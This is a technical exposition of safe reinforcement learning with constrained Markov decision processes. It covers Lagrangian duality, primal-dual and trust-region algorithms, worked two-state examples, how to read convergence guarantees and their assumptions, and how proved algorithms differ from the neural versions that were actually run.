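# The gap between convergence theory and empirical performance in safe reinforcement learning

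## Constrained decision problems and the algorithms that solve them

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping some harmful or costly quantity within a limit. An agent driving a car may have to keep clear of other vehicles, and one moving a robot may have to limit the torque on its joints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of drones that must stay within an altitude corridor and treatment plans with a maximum drug dose.

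Researchers often publish an algorithm for constrained decision problems together with a convergence proof, which shows that the algorithm approaches the best behaviour the constraints allow. The proof tends to cover an idealized algorithm that stores a separate number for every situation and uses exact averages, while the experiments use a neural network that learns from samples. Judging how far the proof applies to the tested program requires understanding the problem that both address. Small cases of that problem can be solved exactly, and the results of both the idealized algorithm and the program can be compared with the exact solution.

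### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). It also has a starting distribution ρ over states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. If it puts all the probability on one action in every state, it is deterministic; if it applies the same rule at every time step, it is stationary. Its discounted return is the expected sum

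R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of the same reward now.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and a cost limit b. The expected discounted cost C(π) has the same formula as the return R(π), with c in place of r. The task is to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b. There may be several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it satisfies every limit.

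The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a policy that incurs no cost in half of its episodes and twice the limit in the other half satisfies the constraint. This is a weak notion of safety, one of seven common ones that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) cover in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some of the others are much stricter and require the total cost, or the cost at every step, to stay under the limit with probability one. They attribute the popularity of the expected form to its similarity to the reward. When cost and reward share a discount factor, a weighted sum of the two is again a discounted return, which ordinary reinforcement learning can optimize. A limit on an expectation can also stand in for a stricter constraint. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of steps in such states, so limiting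 that number, undiscounted, to 0.01 keeps the chance of any visit at or below 1 percent.

### Occupancy measures and the exact solution

The return depends on the policy in a complicated way, because a different action in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. A change of variables removes the complication. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

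x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These shares add up to 1. The return is now R(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and the cost has the same form, so both are linear in x. The shares cannot take just any values, since the agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. For every state s they must satisfy the flow equation

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

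where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the time spent in s. On the right stand the two ways of getting there, by starting in s or by moving there from somewhere else.

In the tabular setting, with finitely many states and actions, the CMDP is therefore a linear program. It has one non-negative variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each cost, and standard software solves it to numerical precision. The solution gives a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total time in s. Szepesvári (2020) proves in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that any policy, even one that remembers the whole past, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and therefore the same return and cost.

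The method needs the transition probabilities, a manageable number of states, and the option of using randomized policies. Szepesvári shows that if policies must be deterministic, even deciding whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. His proof takes the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and ends where it started, and expresses it as a CMDP. The vertices become states, the edges become actions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting vertex. With N vertices, a deterministic policy earns exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it comes back to the start after N steps, which requires completing the full tour. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force the return to equal that value.

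### The Lagrangian and strong duality

Learning algorithms seldom have the transition probabilities, so most of them use a different device. The Lagrangian replaces the hard limit by a price m ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, m) = R(π) − m (C(π) − b).

For a fixed m ≥ 0, maximizing L over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with the penalized reward r − mc. The maximum, g(m), is at least the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ b and so loses nothing through the penalty term. Each m therefore gives an upper bound on the optimum, and the dual problem is to find the m that gives the lowest bound. This is easy in one respect, because g is convex and has only one variable per constraint. Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the optimum.

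*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for CMDPs when rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds, meaning that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. Strong duality is not obvious here because R(π) is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses occupancy measures instead. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two cost limits, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure x, so this policy has the average return and the average cost. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and strong duality follows.

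The Slater condition also keeps the optimal multiplier m* finite. Suppose some policy π′ stays below the limit by a margin ξ > 0. Strong duality gives R* = g(m*) ≥ R(π′) + m*ξ, where R* is the optimal return, so m* ≤ (R* − R(π′))/ξ. A smaller margin may therefore require a larger multiplier.

The theorem assumes that all policies are available. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them, and Paternain and colleagues extend the result to such networks only up to an error that depends on how closely the networks can approximate an arbitrary policy. Uncertainty about the environment is a more serious problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two limits and the policy has to do well in the worst case. The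 dual bound then misses the optimum by a positive amount, which falls to zero when the two limits are equal.

### Three families of algorithms

Primal-dual methods alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier m. The agent runs its current policy to estimate return and cost, adjusts the policy slightly toward higher penalized reward, and then sets the multiplier to max(0, m + η(C(π) − b)), where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the cost C(π) is above the limit b and falls while it is below. Reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO) works this way. These methods are practical because almost any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out the policy step, and nobody has to tune the multiplier by hand. However, the two updates often oscillate around the solution, so the agent swings between obeying the limit and violating it.

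Trust-region methods confine each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy, where estimates from recent data remain fairly reliable. The best-known example is constrained policy optimization (CPO). At each update, it searches this neighbourhood for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. CPO may use a multiplier to solve this problem, but it does not carry the multiplier over to the next update. The method is based on a bound on how much return and cost can change at each update. However, Wachi and colleagues list no guarantee of optimality or safety for CPO in their comparison of algorithms.

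Primal methods that alternate between reward and cost steps, such as constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), do not use a multiplier. The agent compares the estimated cost of its current policy with the limit plus a small tolerance. If the cost is acceptable, the next step aims only to raise the return; otherwise, it aims only to lower the cost. The user has to choose the tolerance, but not an initial value or step size for a multiplier. Since the rule does not use the dual problem, it can still be applied when strong duality fails, as can happen with uncertain transitions.

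### A two-state problem, solved by hand

Even a very small CMDP shows the difference between finding the right Lagrange multiplier and finding the right policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) uses one with two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions. Action a₁ puts the agent in s₁ and earns a reward of 1. Action a₂ puts it in s₂ and earns nothing. The constraint is on the reward itself, which the agent may collect at most half the time. The example is motivated by a robot that should run as fast as possible, even though running strains its joints.

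Let v be the return multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1. It is the discounted share of steps on which the agent takes a₁. The problem is then to make v as large as possible subject to v ≤ 1/2, and the answer is plainly v = 1/2. Moskovitz and colleagues write the problem as a minimization, which reverses the signs, and the Lagrangian becomes

−v + m(v − 1/2) = (m − 1)v − m/2.

For a given multiplier, the best response is the v that makes this expression smallest.

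| Multiplier m | Lagrangian | Best response | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5v − 0.25 | v = 1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5 | every v from 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5v − 0.75 | v = 0 | −0.75 |

When m < 1, the factor m − 1 is negative, so the agent does best by always taking a₁, and it collects twice what the limit allows. When m > 1, the factor is positive, so the agent never takes a₁, which respects the limit but earns nothing. When m = 1, the term with v disappears and all policies do equally well.

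The dual problem, also with its sign reversed, is to find the multiplier that makes the minimum highest. The solution is m = 1, with value −1/2. This is the negative of the true optimum, 1/2, so strong duality holds. The bound from the Slater condition is also tight here. The policy that never takes a₁ has return 0 and margin 1/2, so the multiplier can be at most (1/2 − 0)/(1/2) = 1. Although the multiplier and the optimal value are both correct, the penalized reward at m = 1 is zero everywhere, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may return any policy.

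The policy's effect on the multiplier singles out v = 1/2. The slope of the Lagrangian in m is v − 1/2, so the multiplier would rise at any higher v and fall at any lower v, and m = 1 stays fixed only at v = 1/2. The pair v = 1/2 and m = 1 is a saddle point, meaning that neither side gains by changing alone. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, but an opponent who adapts can exploit any strategy except the uniform one.

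### Why a fixed multiplier is not enough

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the optimal policies of a CMDP are always among the best responses to the optimal multiplier, but that the best responses can include many other policies. If there is only one best response, it solves the CMDP, so a fixed multiplier works. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in the region between them. When both multipliers are 1, every policy is a best response. For any other pair of multipliers, the best response is either to stay in one of the two regions permanently or to return to the middle as often as possible, except when two of these options tie.

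Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a constrained problem can be solved by penalizing cost with a fixed weight. They make an exception for limits close to the lowest or highest attainable value, where either the cost or the reward dominates and the problem is nearly an ordinary MDP. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that stays the same over time cannot, in general, express goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, a wider class that includes constrained problems.

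Experiments with neural networks also offer some support. On five simulated control tasks, Moskovitz and colleagues compared agents trained with a fixed multiplier against their own method, ReLOAD, which keeps adjusting the policy and multiplier together. ReLOAD had the higher final score on a measure that subtracts weighted constraint violations from the reward. The fixed multiplier was estimated by averaging over earlier training runs, so error in the estimate may account for part of the shortfall.

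### Why the best policy may have to be random

The penalized problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every optimal policy of the CMDP is randomized, the penalized problem has both deterministic and randomized solutions, and a solver that returns a deterministic one has not solved the CMDP.

The two-state problem shows this once the starting state is fixed. If the agent starts in s₂ and γ = 0.9, there are four deterministic stationary policies to compare. Taking a₁ everywhere gives v = 1, and switching states at every step gives v = 1/(1 + γ), about 0.53, both over the limit. The other two never leave s₂ and earn nothing. The best feasible deterministic policy therefore earns zero, while an agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step gets v = 1/2. From s₁, the loss from using a deterministic policy is much smaller, since switching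 at every step gives γ/(1 + γ), about 0.47. If the start is random, with equal probability for each state, as in the experiments of Moskovitz and colleagues, staying put yields an average of 1/2. Half the episodes then collect reward on every step and the other half collect none, which the constraint on the average permits.

A stationary policy needs very little randomness to be optimal. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that with K constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most K actions beyond one per state. With a single constraint, the policy therefore needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions. When the example starts in s₂, the agent can always take a₂ in s₁, and in s₂ take a₁ with probability 1/(2 − γ), which is about 0.91 at γ = 0.9. At the same γ, an agent that keeps count of past rewards could reach one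 half with a fixed sequence of actions and no randomness.

The right amount of randomness depends on how likely the agent is to start in each state, whereas in an ordinary MDP a single policy is best from every starting state. Szepesvári illustrates this with another two-state problem, in which only the immediate step matters (γ = 0). In the right state, the agent earns 1 under both the objective and the constrained reward. In the left state, it can stay and earn 0 under both, or move right and earn 1 under the objective and −1 under the constrained reward, whose average must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5 on average. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays, and earns 0.25. If the probability of starting on the left is 0.9, the best policy stays with probability of about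 0.89.

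## Reading a convergence theorem: what it promises and what it assumes

A convergence theorem for a CMDP algorithm usually ends in a short claim, for example that the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy after a certain number of iterations. Claims that look alike can differ in which policy they describe, whether that policy is close to the best one overall, whether the cost limit holds during training or only at the end, and how violations in different episodes add up. The reader should check these points before turning to the assumptions.

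### Which policy the guarantee covers

A primal-dual method produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_T. The easiest result to prove is that their returns and costs are good on average:

(1/T) Σ (R* − R(πₜ)) ≤ ε and (1/T) Σ (C(πₜ) − b) ≤ ε.

This is average-iterate convergence, so no single policy in the sequence has to meet both bounds. In the two-state problem of the previous section, the agent may collect reward at most half the time. A run that alternates between always collecting and never collecting meets both bounds with ε = 0, although half of its policies collect reward twice as often as the limit allows and the other half earn nothing.

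A mixture policy draws one of the stored policies at random for each episode, so its expected return and cost equal the averages above. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out two practical drawbacks in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. The program has to store every policy it has produced, and 10,000 policies with a million parameters each take up about 40 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The constraint also holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy that runs in a given episode may violate it badly.

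Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, a single policy with the same return and cost can in theory replace the mixture. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses such a policy in its proof as a "purely analytical device", but the algorithm never computes or runs it.

Averaging the action probabilities is not a substitute for the mixture. Suppose the agent earns 1 only if it presses a lever at all of the first three steps, and the sequence contains one policy that always presses and one that never does. The mixture earns 1/2 on average, but a policy that presses with probability 1/2 at every step earns only 1/8. Averaging the occupancy measures gives a policy that also earns 1/2. It presses with probability 1/2 at the first step and, if it pressed, keeps pressing, because only the always-pressing policy reaches the states that follow a press. Computing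 this policy requires the transition probabilities or good estimates of them, and Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, consider policy averaging impractical for deep reinforcement learning.

Some theorems instead cover a single policy, drawn at random from the iterates and used in every later episode. Averaged over the draw, its expected return and cost equal those of the mixture, but the drawn policy may itself break the limit. In the alternating run, it does so with probability one half.

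Practitioners keep the policy they have when training stops, and last-iterate convergence is the guarantee closest to this practice. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) defines it as both the optimality gap R* − R(πₜ) and the constraint violation max(0, C(πₜ) − b) tending to zero as t grows. The last lines of the algorithm are still worth reading, because they can change which policy the theorem covers. The method of Lu and colleagues finishes by taking the final Lagrange multiplier and optimizing a new policy for it from the original starting policy. Their theorems cover this new policy, not the one from the last training step.

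### Global optimum, stationary point or altered problem

A global guarantee means that the return approaches the best feasible return. A weaker theorem shows only that the gradient becomes small, so the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves the return to first order. The return is not a concave function of the policy, so such a point can be far from the optimum.

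A policy can have a near-zero gradient and still be far from optimal. Suppose a softmax policy, which makes action probabilities proportional to exponentials of its parameters, chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability p. The expected return is p, and its derivative with respect to the better action's parameter is p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 the derivative is about 0.001, which looks like near-convergence, but the policy earns almost none of the available reward. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) prove global convergence and contrast it with earlier work on human feedback that reached only a stationary policy.

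Many last-iterate proofs cover algorithms that add a bonus for random behaviour or a penalty on large multipliers, because the altered problem has a unique solution and is easier to analyse. The iterates then approach the solution of the altered problem, which can differ from the original one. Lu and colleagues set the weight of these extra terms before the run starts, in proportion to the target error ε, so training for longer does not remove this bias. Kitamura and colleagues instead shrink the weight during training. In their test on a random CMDP with 30 states, a version with a fixed weight and step size settled on a biased solution.

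### Safety during training, and whether errors cancel

A guarantee for the final policy does not restrict the policies used during learning. This matters little in a simulator, but a car that learns on a real road can crash before the final policy exists. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) explicitly allows every policy to violate the constraint during learning, because the agent observes the costs only after choosing a policy. A theorem that guarantees no violation from the first episode therefore has to assume some prior knowledge, such as a policy already known to be safe.

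Theorems about training usually bound two totals over the T episodes. The regret is the total shortfall in return compared with the optimal policy, and the other total measures constraint violation. Either total can have a weak or a strong form. For the constraint, they are

weak violation = max(0, Σ (C(πₜ) − b)),

strong violation = Σ max(0, C(πₜ) − b).

Suppose the cost is 10 over the limit in one episode and 10 under it in the next. With the positive part outside the sum, the violation is max(0, 10 − 10) = 0. With the positive part inside, it is max(0, 10) + max(0, −10) = 10. In the first calculation, the safe episode cancels the unsafe one, which is known as error cancellation. The second calculation gives the strong violation, which counts the unsafe episode in full.

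The same thing happens with reward, since a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best feasible policy, which contributes negative regret. Over the 1,000 episodes of the alternating run, weak regret and weak violation are both zero. Strong regret and strong violation are both 250, because 500 policies exceed the limit by 1/2 and the other 500 fall short of the optimal return by 1/2, in that example's scaled units.

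Ding and colleagues use the weak form, and *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) still does, bounding a "soft" violation with the positive part outside the sum. The difference also matters in practice. Müller and colleagues trace the cancellations to real oscillations of the algorithm, and in their experiments the unregularized methods did not achieve sublinear strong regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes). *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares its method with a competing one on a quadrotor task and a building-control task, averaged over ten runs. The competing method's weight on the constraint swung about three times as widely, and it crossed the cost budget about 4 times as often on the first task and 9 times as often on the second.

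A strong bound is also more useful for choosing a policy to deploy. If the average strong regret and the average strong violation are each at most ε, their sum averages at most 2ε. Neither can be negative, so at least one policy in the sequence has both at or below 2ε. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses a similar argument to select one policy from a mixture. The user still has to evaluate the candidates to find such a policy.

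However, the average error that strong bounds allow tends to fall slowly. Over a million episodes, and ignoring constants, Müller and colleagues' bound of order T^0.93 allows an average error of 0.38 per episode, and Kitamura and colleagues' T^(6/7) bound allows 0.14. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves a regret bound of order T^(5/6), or 0.1 per episode, and shows that the total strong violation stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. Several other algorithms have strong bounds of order √T, which would allow an error of 0.001, but without last-iterate convergence. All these bounds are for the tabular setting.

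Even an algorithm with sublinear strong regret may end with a bad policy. If it makes a serious mistake in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes only 1,000 mistakes in a million episodes, but it never stops making them. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits, with high probability, the number of episodes whose error exceeds a chosen ε, but smaller errors, such as ε/2, may continue forever. Uniform-PAC, the property that Kitamura and colleagues prove, limits the number of mistakes for every ε at once, so with high probability the errors approach zero and the last iterate converges. They note that their algorithm may still violate constraints while it explores.

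### The usual assumptions and how to check them

The Slater condition is the easiest to check. It requires at least one policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin ξ. For many tasks an overly cautious policy is enough, such as one under which a robot hardly moves. The user runs that policy for enough episodes to show that its expected cost is below the limit. Ding and colleagues call the condition mild in practice. The size of the margin can be a harder problem, because many algorithms need it as an input. Liu and colleagues keep the multiplier between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ). At γ = 0.9, the upper end is 20 for a margin of 1 and 200 for a margin of 0.1. In the Uniform-PAC bound of Kitamura and colleagues, the margin appears to the power −7, so halving it multiplies the bound by 128.

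Coverage means that the starting distribution gives every state positive probability. Anyone who controls the simulator can check this, and it is false in most tasks. A walking robot, for example, starts each episode in one of a few postures, never halfway through a fall. Sometimes the assumption is hidden in a constant. The second theorem of Liu and colleagues lists only the Slater condition and a condition on the human evaluators, but its step size for the multiplier depends on a ratio: the share of its time the optimal policy spends in a state, divided by the probability of starting there, taken at the state where this is largest. The ratio is infinite if the optimal policy visits any state in which no episode starts. Their experiment starts uniformly in one of 10 states, so the ratio is at most 10.

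With separated step sizes, the policy adapts much faster than the multiplier and so always stays close to the best response to it. The user sets both step sizes and can compare them with those in the theorem. In one result of Lu and colleagues, the policy step is of order 1/ε and the multiplier step is of order ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these are 10 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100,000. Not every proof needs this separation. Kitamura and colleagues, for example, use the same decreasing step size for both updates.

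For the natural policy gradient, exact gradients are a strong assumption because the algorithm must know the true value of every action in every state. The four main theorems of Lu and colleagues make this assumption, and an appendix deals with errors in the values. If the error in each value is bounded, a lemma used in their proofs leaves a residual error of 2/(1 − γ)² times that bound at their step size. This factor is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. In a small tabular problem, the user can compute the exact values and compare them with the estimates. In a large task, nobody can check the worst error over all state-action pairs, although long simulations from selected pairs can show that it is too large.

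When the algorithm uses function approximation, the theorem assumes bounded approximation bias instead of exact values. Lu and colleagues assume that, for every policy the algorithm produces, the best linear fit is within a fixed distance of the true value at every state-action pair. The bias is zero in the tabular setting. In other settings, one bad fit is enough to refute the assumption, but checking a finite number of fits cannot confirm it without further knowledge of the problem.

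Compatible function approximation estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average choice, using a linear function of the gradient of log π(a | s). The user can ensure that the estimate has this form. The guarantee then depends on how large the error is when an estimate fitted to data from the current policy is applied to the states and actions of the optimal policy. Measuring this error requires data from the optimal policy, which the algorithm has not yet found.

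Fisher non-degeneracy assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the policy's Fisher matrix stays above some positive constant for all parameters, so that every change to the parameters noticeably changes the action probabilities. The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over the states and actions that the policy visits, where g is the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the parameters. The assumption fails for the ordinary tabular softmax policy, because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that it also fails for log-linear policies, in which the action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. In a neural network with ReLU activations, doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged. The assumption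 is therefore false for many policies used in experiments.

### Convergence rates as numbers

Lu and colleagues compare last-iterate guarantees by the number of policy gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of order ε. The comparison is their own, and it favours their results. The earlier work includes Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), Ding and colleagues (2023), Montenegro and colleagues (2024), Mondal and Aggarwal (2026), and an augmented Lagrangian method that Lu's group published earlier in 2026. The numbers for ε = 0.1 below ignore constants and logarithmic factors. These are the main tabular results:

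| Result | Constraints | Evaluations | At ε = 0.1 | Coverage needed | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Multiple | 1/ε² | 100 | Yes | Nested loops |
| Ding and colleagues (2023) | One | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million | Yes | Projection onto a restricted set of policies |
| Montenegro and colleagues | Multiple | 1/ε² | 100 | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Augmented Lagrangian method | Multiple | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million | Yes | Nested loops |
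| Müller and colleagues | Multiple | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion | No | Finite horizon only |
| Lu and colleagues, nested loops | Multiple | 1/ε² | 100 | No | Inner problem solved accurately |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | Multiple | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | No | None listed |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop with warm start | Multiple | 1/ε^3.5 | About 3,200 | No | Accurate first policy |

Nested-loop methods have to optimize the policy almost completely before each change of the multiplier, while single-loop methods make only one policy update, which is closer to common practice.

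With function approximation, the permitted bias matters as much as the rate:

| Result | Constraints | Evaluations at ε = 0.1 | Permitted bias | Bias at ε = 0.1 | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro and colleagues | Multiple | 1 million | Depends on the Fisher constant | Not fixed | Coverage, compatible approximation, Fisher non-degeneracy |
| Augmented Lagrangian method | Multiple | 1 million | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | Coverage, log-linear policy |
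| Ding and colleagues (2023) | One | 1 million | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | Compatible approximation, log-linear policy |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | One | 10,000 | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | Compatible approximation, Fisher non-degeneracy |
| Lu and colleagues | Multiple | About 3,200 | ε⁴ | 0.0001 | Log-linear policy |

A bias of 10⁻¹⁶ is smaller than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, and 10⁻⁸ is below the precision of the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks. A bias of 0.0001 is representable, but at γ = 0.9 the values can be as large as 10, so the fit would have to be accurate to one part in 100,000 everywhere.

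Tightening the target from ε = 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of evaluations by about 3,200 at the rate 1/ε^3.5 and by ten billion at 1/ε¹⁰. The constants that these rates leave out can be even larger. For example, the Uniform-PAC bound of Kitamura and colleagues contains the episode length to the power 25, which is a factor of 10²⁵ in their test problem with 10 steps per episode.

The exponent may also depend on settings that the user chooses. Kitamura and colleagues' best bound grows as 1/ε⁷ and requires the step size to shrink as k^(−11/14), where k is the episode number. Their experiment uses k^(−0.53), which also satisfies the theorem's conditions, but at that setting one term of the bound grows as 1/ε⁶⁷, or about 10⁶⁷ episodes at ε = 0.1. The algorithm converged quickly in the experiment, after the researchers scaled down its exploration bonus by a factor of 1,000. The theorem shows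 that this step size eventually leads to convergence, but it cannot explain why the algorithm converged so quickly.

Published comparisons sometimes disagree about what a theorem covers. Kitamura and colleagues list the algorithm of Müller and colleagues as lacking last-iterate convergence, but Zuo and colleagues list it as having that guarantee. They probably disagree because Müller and colleagues have separate results for two settings. Their proof of last-iterate convergence assumes exact values, and their main result for an unknown environment is the bound on strong regret.

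### A finite-sample bound, term by term

Liu and colleagues study an agent that learns from human judgments of how helpful and how harmless its behaviour is. Their constraint is a lower limit on harmlessness. In each of T iterations, their first algorithm runs trajectories of H steps from every state and every state-action pair, and M evaluators judge each comparison. With a tabular softmax policy and the Slater condition, the average optimality gap is at most of order

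1/√T + L √(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ).

The constraint violation has the same bound. The guarantee is global, but it applies to the average over all iterations, and the positive part is taken after the violations are averaged. Safe policies can therefore offset unsafe ones, and the guarantee does not cover the last policy on its own.

Only the first term shrinks with training, from 0.1 after 100 iterations to 0.01 after 10,000. The third term is the error from cutting off infinite trajectories after H steps. In the paper's experiment, γ = 0.9 and H = 80, so this error is about 0.002. With γ = 0.99 and the same H, it would be about 45, compared with a largest possible return of 100.

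The second term comes from estimating preferences with a limited number of evaluators. The experiment uses M = 16, 64 and 256, for which the square root is about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.15. Even with 256 evaluators and L = 1, this term is larger than the first term after about 50 iterations. L measures how strongly an error in the estimated preference probability affects the estimated difference in return. It can be very large, because evaluators almost always prefer a much better trajectory, and a probability close to 1 gives little information about the size of the difference. For the experiment's logistic preference model, L is about 5 if returns can differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10, as the theorem allows at γ = 0.9. In both cases, the bound on the second term at M = 16 is larger than the largest possible optimality gap.

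The whole bound shrinks as 1/√T if H grows as log T and M as T log T. For 10,000 iterations, again ignoring constants, each comparison would need about 92,000 evaluators. The experiment has 10 states and 4 actions, and it simulates the evaluators. The first algorithm's optimality gap fell quickly and then levelled off. Going from 16 to 64 evaluators helped, but going to 256 made almost no further difference, and the constraint violation hardly depended on the number of evaluators. The plateau fits the form of the bound, but the bound does not predict its height.

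A second algorithm needs fewer comparisons per iteration, but its bound is much weaker. The term that shrinks with training is d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of state-action pairs and T is the number of iterations. With d = 40, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 26 billion iterations. The prescribed step size for the multiplier is also impractical. For a run of a million iterations on a problem of this size with γ = 0.9, the step size is over 3,000, so a violation of 0.01 would raise the multiplier from zero to its maximum permitted value in a single update.

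## Comparing the proved algorithm with the program that was run

A convergence theorem applies to an experiment only if the experiment ran the algorithm the theorem covers. Papers often give that algorithm in the main text and the program that was run in an appendix, under a name such as "practical version". Some differences between the two appear only in a table of settings or in the code.

To find the differences between the analysed algorithm and the program, the reader goes through the algorithm line by line, notes what each line computes, from which data, how accurately and with which constants, and then finds the part of the program that does the same job. A difference may be harmless, such as turning a lower limit on a benefit into an upper limit on a cost. The theorem may also allow for it through an error term, which the reader can then estimate. Any other difference breaks an assumption,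 and the theorem no longer covers the program. Comparing in the other direction can also reveal lines of the program that have no counterpart in the analysis.

The cases below cover five common replacements. The approximations in CPO's update and the neural version of ReLOAD call for the same comparison.

### An exact step becomes a mini-batch step

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* contains an analysed algorithm, REP-PD-TEG, and a neural version, REP-PD-NN. In a low-rank CMDP, each state-action pair and each possible next state has a d-dimensional vector, and the transition probability is the inner product of the two. There may be infinitely many states, and the agent has to learn both sets of vectors from data. The constraint is a lower limit on a utility.

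In each round, REP-PD-TEG collects three transitions and refits its model of the environment by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes all the transitions observed so far most probable. It then adds a bonus to the reward and the utility of state-action pairs that the data cover poorly. Finally, it computes the best policy for the penalized problem in the learned model and updates the multiplier. REP-PD-NN replaces almost all of these steps. In the table, a critic is a network that estimates future reward or cost, a mini-batch is a small random sample of the stored data, and ξ is the Slater margin.

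| Line | REP-PD-TEG (analysed) | REP-PD-NN (program) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Finite set, whose size multiplies the bound | Continuous |
| Data | Draws a state from the occupancy measure of the latest policy, then takes three actions, each with some chance of a uniformly random choice | Stores every step of the policy in training, after a warm-up period |
| Model | Exact maximum-likelihood fit to all data, over a finite class that includes the true model | Gradient step on a mini-batch, with a neural network and a different objective |
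| Bonus | Raises reward and utility where data are scarce | None |
| Policy | Exact optimum in the learned model | Gradient step based on learned critics |
| Multiplier | Uses the policy's value in the learned model, a step size from the theorem and a cap of 2/ξ | Uses the cost of one finished episode, a step size chosen by the user and no cap |
| Output | The policies from all rounds | The last policy |

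The difference in the first row is enough to put the neural experiments outside the theorem, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of actions and a robot with continuous controls has infinitely many. According to the paper, another learning method can replace maximum likelihood for fitting the model if its predictions are accurate enough on all three kinds of transition that the algorithm collects. The spectral method behind REP-PD-NN would need its own proof of this, the paper notes. However, REP-PD-NN does not collect the three kinds of transition.

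The missing bonus changes how the agent explores. In REP-PD-TEG, the bonus makes unfamiliar actions look better than the data justify, so the agent tries them and corrects its estimates. In REP-PD-NN, the agent explores only through the randomness of its policy, which does not favour unfamiliar actions.

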